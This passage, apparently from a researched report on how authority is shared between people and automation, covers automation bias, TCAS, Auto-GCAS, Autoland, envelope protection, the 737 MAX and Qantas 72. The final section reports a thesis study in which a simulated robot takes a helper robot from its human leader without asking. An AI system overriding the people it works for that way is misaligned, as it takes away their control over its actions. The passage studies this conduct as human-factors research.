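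PRAIM offers a rough test of this, because the AI also assessed the mammograms in the control group without showing its results to the radiologists. Among examinations that the AI considered normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 when at least one of them was using the AI system, and 2.3 per 10,000 when neither was. We would expect this difference if the tag made them less careful. But the comparison rests on only 45 cancers and doesn't adjust for differences between the radiologists, so it could easily be misleading. The radiologists also recalled slightly more women from the tagged group when using the AI system (12.3 per 1,000) than when not using it (10.8), so they didn't simply accept the tag.

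With the safety net, the radiologist decides first, so a mistake by the AI can't influence that decision. The alert points to a particular area, so the second look is not independent, but by then the radiologist knows that the AI disagrees and has to settle the disagreement.

Radiologists might still read less carefully if they expect the safety net to catch their mistakes. Eisemann and colleagues assume that the 204 cancers would have been missed without the safety net, which is true only if the radiologists read as carefully with it as they would have without it. The letter-search experiments are mildly reassuring, since people who knew a second inspector would follow searched no less than people working alone. But those participants worked for about an hour, while a radiologist may use a safety net for years.

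### Keeping the second check independent

Some direct evidence supports blinding the second checker to the first one's results. Cymek cites an earlier study of mammogram reading in which pairs detected marginally more cancers, but also raised slightly more false alarms, when the second radiologist could not see the first one's diagnosis. Sharing results had its own advantage in the letter search, where second inspectors who saw their partner's marks raised only 0.4 false alarms each, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

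Blinded checkers will also disagree more openly, and someone has to decide who is right. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a British study in which the radiologists making the ordinary decision could not see the AI's output. If they decided not to recall a woman the AI had flagged for recall, two or three senior radiologists reviewed the case and could see the areas the AI had marked as suspicious. A busy flight deck has no such panel, so blinding suits decisions that can wait.

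Requiring people to make their own judgement first is easier to adapt. In the diversion example, the captain could choose an airport before seeing the planner's ranking. However, the evidence for this remedy is indirect. PRAIM showed that a safety net can find cancers, but it did not compare showing alerts after the radiologist's judgement with showing the same alerts before it.

In Skitka's experiment, telling students that they must verify the aid's recommendations did not significantly reduce their errors, and neither did displaying the word "verify" beside each recommendation. Training that explained automation bias helped students reject wrong recommendations. They followed an average of 2.6 of the six, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events.

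The evidence on accountability is mixed. As described earlier, trying to make pilots more accountable had no significant effect on their errors. In the letter search, inspectors who knew that a partner would see their marks spent 8.9 seconds on each image, compared with 7.6 for people working alone, but the difference was not quite significant. Cymek suggests giving inspectors feedback and making each one accountable for the result. Feedback may matter more, because in the circuit-board experiment, students working after the robot felt just as responsible as those working alone and thought they had done just as well, yet they missed about twice as many of its errors.

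## Who has the last word when automation steps in?

A checker that can only raise an alert depends on someone else to respond. Engineers have also built systems that tell a pilot exactly what to do, take over the controls, or hold the aircraft inside limits whatever the pilot commands. These systems differ mainly in whether the pilot or the automation can override the other.

| Arrangement | Examples | What the pilot can still do |
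|---|---|---|
| The system gives an order and the pilot flies it | Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) | Refuse, although the rules allow this only to avoid a greater danger |
| The system acts and the pilot can override it | Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), Garmin Autoland, Boeing's flight limits | Take back control or push through the limit |
| The system limits what the pilot can do | Airbus's flight limits | Fly freely inside the limits |

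Only Airbus's limits give the pilot no direct way to overrule the machine. With the others, the controls let the pilot overrule it, but the pilot may be unconscious, short of time or required by a rule to obey.

### An order that outranks the air traffic controller

TCAS picks up radio signals from nearby aircraft and estimates whether any will come dangerously close. It first announces "traffic, traffic". If the danger grows, it issues an order such as "climb" or "descend", formally called a resolution advisory, and the pilot flies the manoeuvre. TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, according to an estimate in *TCAS RA not followed*, a presentation by Blajev and Drozdowski for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol.

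If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two systems have to send them in opposite directions. The system that identifies the threat first picks a direction and sends the other a message ruling out the same choice. If both pick the same direction at the same moment, the system with the higher transponder address, a fixed identification number, reverses its choice, which formally makes the system with the lower address the leader. The choice of leader doesn't depend on the aircraft's size or the captain's experience, so the systems can settle it almost instantly.

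On 1 July 2002, two crews received such a pair of orders, and only one crew obeyed. A Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich, working alone while a colleague rested, did not notice the conflict in time. The sequence below comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German air accident investigation agency.

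| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | The pilot flying pushes the nose down as TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent |
| 34 | | The crew begins to descend |
| 33 | A copilot points out the order to climb, and the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
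| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb, and the copilot points this out | |

The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died. The investigators concluded that the collision would not have happened if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

The Tupolev's crew were alert and had been discussing the other aircraft for more than a minute, but they had no clear rule about whether to follow TCAS or the controller. The BFU found that the regulations and manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, a blog article, adds that one TCAS manual called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller came first.

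The copilot who pointed out the order twice had no official role on the flight. This may have made his objection easier to dismiss, but the rules were so unclear that a more senior pilot might have lost the argument too.

According to MiGFlug, the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, changed its rules in November 2003 so that a TCAS order takes precedence over a controller's instruction. The flight-operations group OPSGROUP says pilots may disobey the order only to avoid a greater danger, such as hitting the ground or stalling.

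The rule is needed because each TCAS order is safe only if the other aircraft follows its own order, which the first crew cannot see. It does not depend on TCAS having better judgement than the controller, whose instruction to the Tupolev to descend would have been reasonable if the Boeing had stayed level. According to FlightGlobal, the BFU reasoned that the design of TCAS allows only one response to an order, which is to follow it, even if the crew has to depart from the controller's instructions.

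### How faithfully pilots obey

Pilots still often fail to fly the orders correctly. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 orders lasting at least eight seconds, using 12 months of radar recordings that covered more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace.

Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, report that pilots followed only 38% of orders, while 58% were ignored, flown too weakly or flown in the opposite direction. Airbus, citing the April 2021 edition of the same study, says pilots flew 58.7% correctly. These results seem to conflict, probably because the researchers scored the flights in two ways.

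The stricter method compared the aircraft's vertical speed with the required speed a fixed time after the order, starting at eight seconds. Pilots have five seconds to respond, and an aircraft in level flight then needs about 3.1 seconds of normal acceleration to reach the required descent of 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who followed the standard exactly would therefore narrowly fail at eight seconds. The more lenient method allowed for the reaction time and the acceleration.

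Even in the figures Airbus cites, compliance was poor for the orders that demand the biggest change. Pilots flew only 33.7% of the "climb" and "descend" orders correctly, changed the flight path without reaching the target in another 44.2%, and got the remaining 22.1% wrong. Airline pilots generally complied better than those flying cargo, military or business aircraft. The radar data do not show why pilots failed to comply, and some may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they were safe.

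A simulator study suggests that many failures to comply are brief. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied fully in 68% of runs but complied for an average of 96.6% of each order's duration. Training improved their performance.

Another remedy is to have the autopilot carry out the order. Airbus offers a function that does this, or guides the pilot through the manoeuvre if the autopilot is off. In Pritchett and Fleming's study, automatic flying increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced the time in compliance during crossing climbs, where one aircraft has to climb through the other's altitude. Pilots may be especially reluctant to let the autopilot fly them towards the aircraft they are trying to avoid.

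### A system that takes the controls

Auto-GCAS is for pilots who may be unable to follow an order. Hard turns in a fighter can drain blood from a pilot's brain and make them pass out, and a pilot in cloud or darkness can lose track of which way is up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA.

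Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how it works:

1. The system uses the aircraft's navigation equipment to find its position on a digital map of the terrain.
2. It predicts the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the ground that the aircraft could reach, given its position and current manoeuvre.
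4. It compares the path with the profile, using a model of how the aircraft would perform in an emergency recovery.
5. If a collision is imminent, it waits until the last moment, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is clear.

The pilot can override the recovery, and can also switch the system off before or during a flight.

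Development began in 1984 and took three decades. The first version measured height with a radar altimeter, and the digital map came in the early 1990s. The strongest case for letting the system take over the controls came from a Defense Department analysis in 2005–06. It found that the rate of these crashes had not fallen even though the services had added many ground warning systems. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and a disoriented pilot may pull the wrong way. Pilots also switched off warning systems that sounded too often.

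### Why avoiding nuisance came before avoiding the ground

The designers of Auto-GCAS ranked their goals. The system had to do no harm, then avoid impeding the pilot, and only then avoid a collision. Ranking collision avoidance last, even though it is the system's purpose, makes sense if pilots can switch off a system that gets in their way.

Suppose one version would prevent 98% of ground collisions if always left on, but it intervenes needlessly so often that pilots switch it off on half of their flights. If collisions are equally likely on every flight, it prevents 49% of them. Another version that would prevent only 90%, but that pilots leave on for 95% of flights, prevents 85.5%. A needless, unexpected 5g pull can also ruin an attack or break up a formation.

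To find out what pilots would accept, test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The researchers measured the time left before even the hardest recovery would fail to clear the ground. Earlier work had used height, which is a poor guide for fighters because a pilot can fly safely at 200 feet over a plain but be in danger at several thousand feet in a steep dive.

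The tests showed that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The researchers called this interval the nuisance budget. At 500 knots, an aircraft covers about 390 metres in that time.

The budget also limits how inaccurate the system can be. Let *e* be the safety margin, in seconds, that the system needs to allow for errors in the map, the aircraft's position and its predicted performance. To be safe, the recovery must start at least *e* seconds before the last possible moment. To avoid being a nuisance, it must start no more than 1.5 seconds before. Both are possible only if

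*e* ≤ 1.5 seconds.

If the errors required a two-second margin, no setting would satisfy both conditions. The designers would have to annoy pilots or accept more crashes until they had a better map or better sensors.

A version for light aircraft shows that a system can be good at preventing crashes and still be a nuisance. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested it in more than 60,000 simulated conditions, and it protected the aircraft in 98.5% of them. When they applied it to recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, it would have taken control unnecessarily at least once on over 30% of them.

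Many of the needless activations were near airports. For instance, the system would have intervened when pilots practised emergency landings, or touched down and immediately took off again. It was able to suppress activations near runways, but sometimes failed to do so. Errors in the recorded altitudes can also produce false activations, so the true share may be somewhat lower. Even so, few private pilots would leave such a system switched on.

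### How pilots came to trust it

Fighter pilots fiercely resisted Auto-GCAS at first, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from the air-safety society ASASI. Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, found that some decision-makers still believed good pilots do not crash. Several test pilots thought the system would help their colleagues but that they would not need it themselves.

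The research team surveyed and interviewed 15 of these test pilots. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) analysed the interviews in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* and concluded that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability and a manoeuvre that matched their training. Most said they would be comfortable with level 7 on Sheridan's scale, at which the machine acts and then informs the person. Most of the engineers chose the same level.

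Eleven of the pilots drew how their trust in the system had changed relative to what it could do. They tended to start out trusting it too little and to end only slightly below the right level. But these pilots had helped test the system and knew its engineers, so they probably viewed it more favourably than an ordinary squadron would.

The air force therefore followed operational pilots after the system entered service. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021), an Air Force Research Laboratory presentation, summarises three years of results for the F-16.

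| Year of the study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Had experienced an activation | Level of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | About 10% | Varied, moderate at best |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | About 20% | Moderate to high |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | About 34% | Very high |

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS, early faults caused uncertainty, and some units flew with it turned off. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, found that pilots attributed faults to hardware problems and that activations did not damage the system's reputation. A new kind of nuisance became a growing concern in the second year, but by the third, pilots understood it and knew a fix was coming. By then, the system was also part of pilot training, and nearly everyone had heard about the aircraft it had saved.

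One rescue was particularly influential because it was captured on video. A student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the F-16 dived towards the ground. According to AOPA's *automation saves another pilot*, the student later told NASA engineers about waking to hear the instructor shouting "recover, recover" from another aircraft. The instructor had noticed the problem and spoken up, as a good monitoring pilot should, but the student could not respond.

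The rise in trust is convincing, but the study can't separate the effects of the video, the training and pilots' own experience. Fewer pilots answered the survey each year, and those who still distrusted the system may have been less likely to take part.

#### Trust that changes how pilots fly

The F-16's head-up display shows two arrowheads that move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the ground and meet when the recovery begins. They make the system predictable and give pilots a chance to pull up first. Test pilots disagreed about whether to show them by default, because pilots could also use them to judge how low they could fly. Three of the 15 said having Auto-GCAS would change the way they flew, and one had already felt more comfortable flying lower.

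By the third year of the field study, pilots were using the arrowheads in training and operations for strafing, in which they dive to fire at ground targets. The arrowheads could make strafing safer or encourage pilots to dive closer to the ground. To find out, researchers would need to compare how low pilots fly with and without them, as Koltai and colleagues proposed.

#### How many aircraft it has saved

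In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, AFRL credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said in December 2026 that the system had saved at least that many, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). But Lockheed Martin's page still describes installations planned for 2020 as upcoming, so its count may be several years old.

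A count of rescues leaves out crashes that the system did not prevent, so it does not measure how often the system fails. But an unconscious pilot in a dive would almost certainly have died without the system, so even a dozen rescues are strong evidence that it works when needed.

Israel is about to install the automatic ground collision avoidance system on its F-16s. After an F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up installation on Taiwan's F-16s, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will also begin fitting the system to two of its jets.

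### A simple monitor for a complex controller

The light-aircraft system that Hook and colleagues tested follows a design called run-time assurance. Engineers use it when a controller is too complex to prove safe, for example because it was trained on data. They add a simple monitor and a simple backup controller. The complex controller normally flies the aircraft, and the monitor repeatedly checks whether the backup could still rescue the aircraft.

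For protection from terrain, let *m*(*x*) be the smallest clearance above the ground that the backup would achieve if it took over with the aircraft in state *x*, meaning its position, speed and attitude. Let *x*′ be the state expected at the next check, and *b* a margin for error. The rule is then:

If *m*(*x*′) > *b*, the complex controller continues. Otherwise, the backup takes over now.

The monitor has to predict whether recovery will still be possible at its next check, because an aircraft can be well clear of a mountain and still be one second away from the point where it can no longer avoid a crash.

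The advantage is that engineers only have to prove that the monitor, the backup and the switch between them work, without predicting everything the complex controller might do. In Auto-GCAS, the pilot takes the place of the complex controller, since nobody can certify what a pilot will do next.

The protection is also narrow, since a terrain monitor will not detect that the aircraft is flying to the wrong airport. The backup must also have a safe action available, which the automated pilot in the surveillance experiment described earlier did not always have. Returning control is safe only if the original controller is fit to resume. The student pilot woke up during the recovery, but a pilot who stayed unconscious might soon have needed a second recovery.

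### An automatic landing that the pilots allowed

Garmin's Autoland can keep control until the aircraft has stopped. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically if the pilot appears unable to fly. It chooses an airport using factors such as weather, fuel and runway length, broadcasts its plans by radio, lands and shuts down the engines. A pilot can cancel it by pressing the autopilot disconnect button.

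Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and Autoland engaged automatically and landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver. The system broadcast automated radio messages that the pilot was incapacitated, but the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were still able to fly. They let Autoland continue because they were in cloud and icing conditions above mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed.

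Autoland had started because the pilots might have been incapacitated, and they kept it on because they judged that it would reduce the risk. The landing shows that Autoland can work in a real emergency, but not how well it detects incapacitation, since it reported that the pilots were incapacitated when they were not.

### Hard limits and resistible limits

Modern Airbus and Boeing airliners can also restrain a pilot throughout a flight. This is called envelope protection, after the "envelope" of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. In normal operation, an Airbus with computerised controls will not bank beyond 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the sidestick. The computers also prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft or overloading its structure. A Boeing 777 or 787 resists the pilot but can be overridden. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, for example,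 the control wheel pushes back, but a pilot who applies enough force can bank further.

The best argument for hard limits is that they let pilots use all of the aircraft's safe performance without hesitation. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the sidestick fully back, and the computers will hold the aircraft just short of a stall. If pilots can override the limits, they have to find that point themselves while frightened and short of time, and they may hit the mountain by pulling too gently or stall the aircraft by pulling too hard.

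The best argument for limits that pilots can override is that designers can't foresee every emergency. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific after an engine problem. The crew recovered with loads of around 5g, about twice what the aircraft's designers had planned for. The dive damaged the aircraft, but everyone survived. A hard limit of 2.5g might have made the recovery too slow. Supporters of hard limits can reply that such limits might also have stopped the aircraft from rolling into the dive.

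Airbus's limits are not absolute. The computers remove some of the protections if they lose reliable data, and pilots can force this by switching off certain data sources. But that takes time and knowledge of the system, so it is a poor substitute for pushing harder on a control. Accident rates do not show which approach is better, because the two manufacturers' aircraft also differ in age, routes and crew training.

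### Does the case for machine authority hold up?

The argument for letting a machine act without asking has three premises:

1. The person may be unable to respond or may respond wrongly.
2. There is too little time to ask the person or find someone else to help.
3. The machine is reliable in this particular situation.

If all three premises are true, waiting for a person's consent would lead to deaths and prevent few mistakes. But they are better supported for some systems than for others.

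**The person may be unable to respond.** This is clearly true of fighter pilots, as the unconscious student shows. It is less often true of airline crews, because both pilots would have to be incapacitated at once. The Tupolev's crew, for example, could have followed TCAS. The case for obeying TCAS therefore depends less on human weakness than on the need for two aircraft to make compatible choices, which is a good reason to give its instructions priority even over an alert and skilful pilot.

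**Time is short.** An Auto-GCAS recovery begins with at most 1.5 seconds to spare, which leaves no time for discussion. Part of this shortage is deliberate, because Auto-GCAS waits to avoid interrupting pilots who are flying low on purpose. Inagaki's example of an engine failure during take-off also leaves too little time for discussion. With TCAS, a crew has time to fly the manoeuvre but little time to debate it. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds and spent the first few deciding whom to obey. Autoland may fly for many minutes, so lack of time is rarely a reason to use it. It needs strong evidence that the pilot can't fly, or a pilot's agreement.

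**The machine is reliable.** To meet this condition, a machine must act when necessary and rarely otherwise. The F-16 system comes close. Its design goal is to prevent 98% of ground collisions, and pilots tested its limit on needless interventions. The light-aircraft version prevents collisions just as well but intervenes needlessly too often. Reliability also depends on the map and sensors, since a false reading can make an otherwise working machine intervene by mistake.

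Even if all three premises are true, they only justify letting the machine act first, not preventing the pilot from stopping it. An override makes no difference if the pilot is unconscious, and it is useful if the machine is wrong. It is dangerous when the pilot is awake but mistaken, such as when a pilot disoriented in cloud fights a correct recovery.

Let *q* be the share of overrides that would be mistakes, *L*<sub>p</sub> the average loss when a pilot wrongly stops the machine, and *L*<sub>m</sub> the average loss when a pilot can't stop a machine that is wrong. Removing the override makes sense only if

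*q* × *L*<sub>p</sub> > (1 − *q*) × *L*<sub>m</sub>.

If the two losses are equal, more than half of all overrides would have to be mistakes. The field study of Auto-GCAS focused mainly on pilots' trust, which is a poor measure of *q*. An air force could estimate *q* by reviewing recorded overrides and simulating what would have happened without them.

The same calculation helps explain the disagreement between Airbus and Boeing. Hard limits make sense if pilots who try to exceed them are nearly always wrong, but it makes sense to let pilots override the limits if the exceptions are common or serious enough.

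## Can a person catch an intervention that is wrong?

A pilot's power to override a machine only helps if the pilot can tell in time that the machine is wrong. Normally the pilot acts and the machine checks. When the machine intervenes, they suddenly switch roles, and the pilot has to check an action that is already under way.

### Five steps and a time limit

To stop a mistaken intervention, a person has to:

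1. notice that something has changed
2. identify the system that is causing it
3. judge that the system is wrong
4. know how to stop it
5. stop it.

Let *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>5</sub> be the time each step takes, and *T* the time between the start of the intervention and the point at which nobody can prevent the harm. The person succeeds only if

*t*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub> + *t*<sub>3</sub> + *t*<sub>4</sub> + *t*<sub>5</sub> ≤ *T*.

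If the steps take 2, 6, 6, 4 and 2 seconds, the pilot needs 20 seconds to counter a wrong intervention. If the intervention does its damage in 15 seconds, the pilot will be too late even after doing everything right. Faster reflexes would save little time, because the pilot spends 16 of the 20 seconds working out what is happening and what to do.

Pilots can also counter the effect before they understand the cause. If the nose drops, a pilot pulls back at once. This skips the three slowest steps but leaves the cause in place, so the pilot has to pull back again if the machine pushes the nose down again.

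### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, killing all 157 on board. On both flights, false data from one sensor caused an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly.

The system was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and either of two sensors showed too high an angle, MCAS could move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS began again five seconds after they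 released the switches. To stop it for good, they had to set two cutout switches. This disconnected the electric trim, so they then had to trim the aircraft by hand.

#### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions Boeing made when assessing the danger of MCAS acting by mistake. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with normal movements of the controls, that this would take no exceptional skill or strength, that pilots would act immediately to trim away the extra force on the controls, and that they would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised. None of the four assumptions includes a time in seconds. They were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

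Boeing also had pilots try the failure in a simulator, but the test included only the stabiliser's movement, not the faulty sensor that might cause it. The pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn, but got none of the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in time, so it classed the hazard as "major", the second lowest of four categories.

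#### What the crews faced

Around take-off on both accident flights, before MCAS could act, the captain's control column began shaking to warn of a stall, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. When MCAS then lowered the nose, the stall warning could have made this seem correct, since pilots lower the nose to recover from a stall. But the warning and the intervention both relied on the same bad sensor, so the warning was not independent evidence that the intervention was right. The Lion Air first officer asked a controller for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed, apparently looking for an independent source.

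The first MCAS movement on the Lion Air flight lasted 10 seconds. The crew trimmed the nose back up, and about five seconds later MCAS lowered it again. The crew then had the flaps out for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting. A crew that knew this could have left them out. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but only partly for the last few. Such shortfalls accumulate, so if a crew reverses 90% of each movement, ten movements leave the aircraft as far out of trim as one uncorrected movement.

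A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. After the aircraft had trimmed itself nose-down several times, they noticed what it was doing. The captain set the cutout switches, then moved them back to normal. The problem returned almost immediately, which indicated that the trim system was responsible. The captain cut the trim off again, and the crew flew the rest of the way with manual trim. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, none of which pointed directly to the stabiliser.

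Before the Ethiopian flight, the FAA had issued an emergency directive instructing pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. The captain only partly reversed the first MCAS movement, which lasted nine seconds, but fully reversed the second. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and, judging by the flight data, used them. They had apparently completed all five steps. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. The data show two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the switches were back on. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS moved the stabiliser again and the nose dropped.

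Stopping a machine doesn't undo what it has already done, so the time limit has to allow time for a sixth step, repairing the damage. On the 737 MAX, repair was harder because the switches that stopped MCAS also disabled the electric trim that pilots would normally use to bring the nose back up.

#### The safety board's criticism

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. None of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman as saying that the accident crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed".

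The NTSB based its account of the flights on preliminary accident reports and acknowledged that training and experience also affect how pilots respond. But its criticism of the certification process doesn't depend on exactly what each pilot did. Boeing had not tested its assumptions under the conditions a faulty sensor would create, and FAA guidance did not clearly call for such tests. The FAA and industry had warned in a joint 2002 study that methods for predicting human error were unsatisfactory.

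The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that it check the same assumptions on other airliners, develop better ways to test them, and require systems that show pilots which action is most urgent when several alerts appear at once.

### Qantas Flight 72

Pilots had some time to respond on the 737 MAX but almost none on Qantas Flight 72. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes how an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth in October 2008 suddenly pitched down at 37,000 feet, injuring at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

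The A330 has three units that measure its motion through the air, and its flight-control computers compared the angle of attack from all three. If a reading from either of the first two units differed sharply from the others, the computers ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for almost every fault. But on this flight, one unit sent repeated false spikes, and the computers could accept a spike that arrived 1.2 seconds after another. They responded as if the aircraft were at a dangerous angle of attack.

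The crew had two minutes of warning that something was wrong, but they could not tell from it what was coming. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew heard brief stall (flying too slowly) and overspeed (flying too fast) warnings. The captain noticed that his own airspeed and altitude readings were fluctuating while the other instruments were steady, so he correctly judged his display to be unreliable and flew by the others. However, according to the ATSB, none of the messages at that stage indicated a problem with the flight controls.

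When the nose dropped, the captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The computers' nose-down command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not strapped in up to the ceiling. The aircraft lost 690 feet before the captain could return it to its altitude.

Less than three minutes later the aircraft dropped again, less severely. *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2009), an interim ATSB report, places the second drop shortly after the crew switched one of the flight-control computers off and on, as a message on the screen required. The timing shows how little the crew could know about whether following the instructions would help, though it does not prove that the reset caused the drop.

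Identifying the source of the fault took far longer than the two minutes available. About half an hour after the fault began, engineers on the ground told the crew by satellite phone that the messages seemed to have the faulty unit in common. Ten minutes later, the crew switched off a flight-control computer at the engineers' suggestion, but the false warnings continued. The pilots were also wrong about which mode the flight controls were in, and the captain descended cautiously in case the nose dropped again.

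The ATSB judged the crew's response timely and appropriate. Greater skill would not have prevented the injuries, because they happened before the sidestick had any effect. The argument for accepting such a risk is that it was extremely rare, with only one known case in more than 28 million flight hours, and the ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused anything worse. The command was also brief, so the captain could recover once it ended, whereas MCAS kept activating again.

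### Does it help to ask first?

If a machine asks before it takes over, the person knows which system is acting and can judge the decision before anything happens. Some of the slowest steps then take place when delay does less harm. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, compared forced and voluntary handovers at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory.

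Twenty-four Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flying hours did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, changing radio settings, tracking a target and managing fuel. A program estimated their workload from the tasks under way. When the estimate rose too high, the automation either took over a task (forced) or suggested that the pilot hand it over (voluntary). Pilots could not refuse a forced handover or take the task back. The automation was deliberately imperfect, with a target score of 80% on three tasks and 85% on tracking.

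The researchers also varied the display. The transparent version showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for a handover, and let pilots adjust some of the automation's decision rules. The opaque version showed only the switches. Each pilot worked for 10 minutes under each of the four combinations. The researchers measured performance, eye movements, pupil size and heart activity, gave pilots questionnaires, and paused the simulation to ask them about the situation. The table shows some of the averages.

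| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload as pilots rated it after each session (0–100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Perceiving the current state (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Understanding the situation (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipating what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Share of viewing time on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

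Voluntary handover most clearly improved pilots' understanding. This was partly to be expected, because one question was about which tasks had been automated, and pilots who had flipped the switches themselves would find that easier to answer. Pilots also did better on the radio task with voluntary handovers. But they were significantly better at perceiving the current state with forced handovers, and the type of handover had no significant overall effect on workload.

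Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparent displays raised workload and weakened awareness, and recommend opaque displays with voluntary handovers as the default. Their averages give only mixed support for the claims about workload and awareness. Pilots understood the situation better with the opaque display but anticipated events much better with the transparent one. The workload finding is based mainly on multitasking efficiency and the warning-light task, but according to the report's description of its scoring, pilots did better on both with the transparent display. Pilots' ratings of their own workload did not differ significantly between displays. Removing explanations from a cockpit on this evidence would be premature.

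The display had no significant effect on trust. Voluntary handover increased trust in the combined analysis, but not significantly in the trust questionnaires alone. The only individual measure it significantly affected was how much pilots watched the fuel task while it was automated. Vogl and colleagues count less watching as greater trust, but a pilot who watches less may also miss more errors. The experiment did not test whether pilots could catch a wrong takeover, which would require some handovers that made matters worse.

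#### Offering authority afterwards

A machine can also act first and offer the person more control later. In *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kroon (2025) tested whether this restores trust. Thirty people each led two robots in a simulated search for disaster victims. One robot explored independently, and the other helped wherever the leader sent it. After about four minutes, the independent robot took the helper for its own task without asking, and the leader could not prevent it.

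The robot then promised to do better. For half of the participants, it also began recommending actions instead of deciding on them, and offered a button to stop it from requesting the helper. Nine of these 15 people used the button. Trust fell during the task in both groups, and the difference between them was not significant. The simulation also became much slower as it ran, which may have lowered trust by itself. A study this small could easily miss a modest effect.

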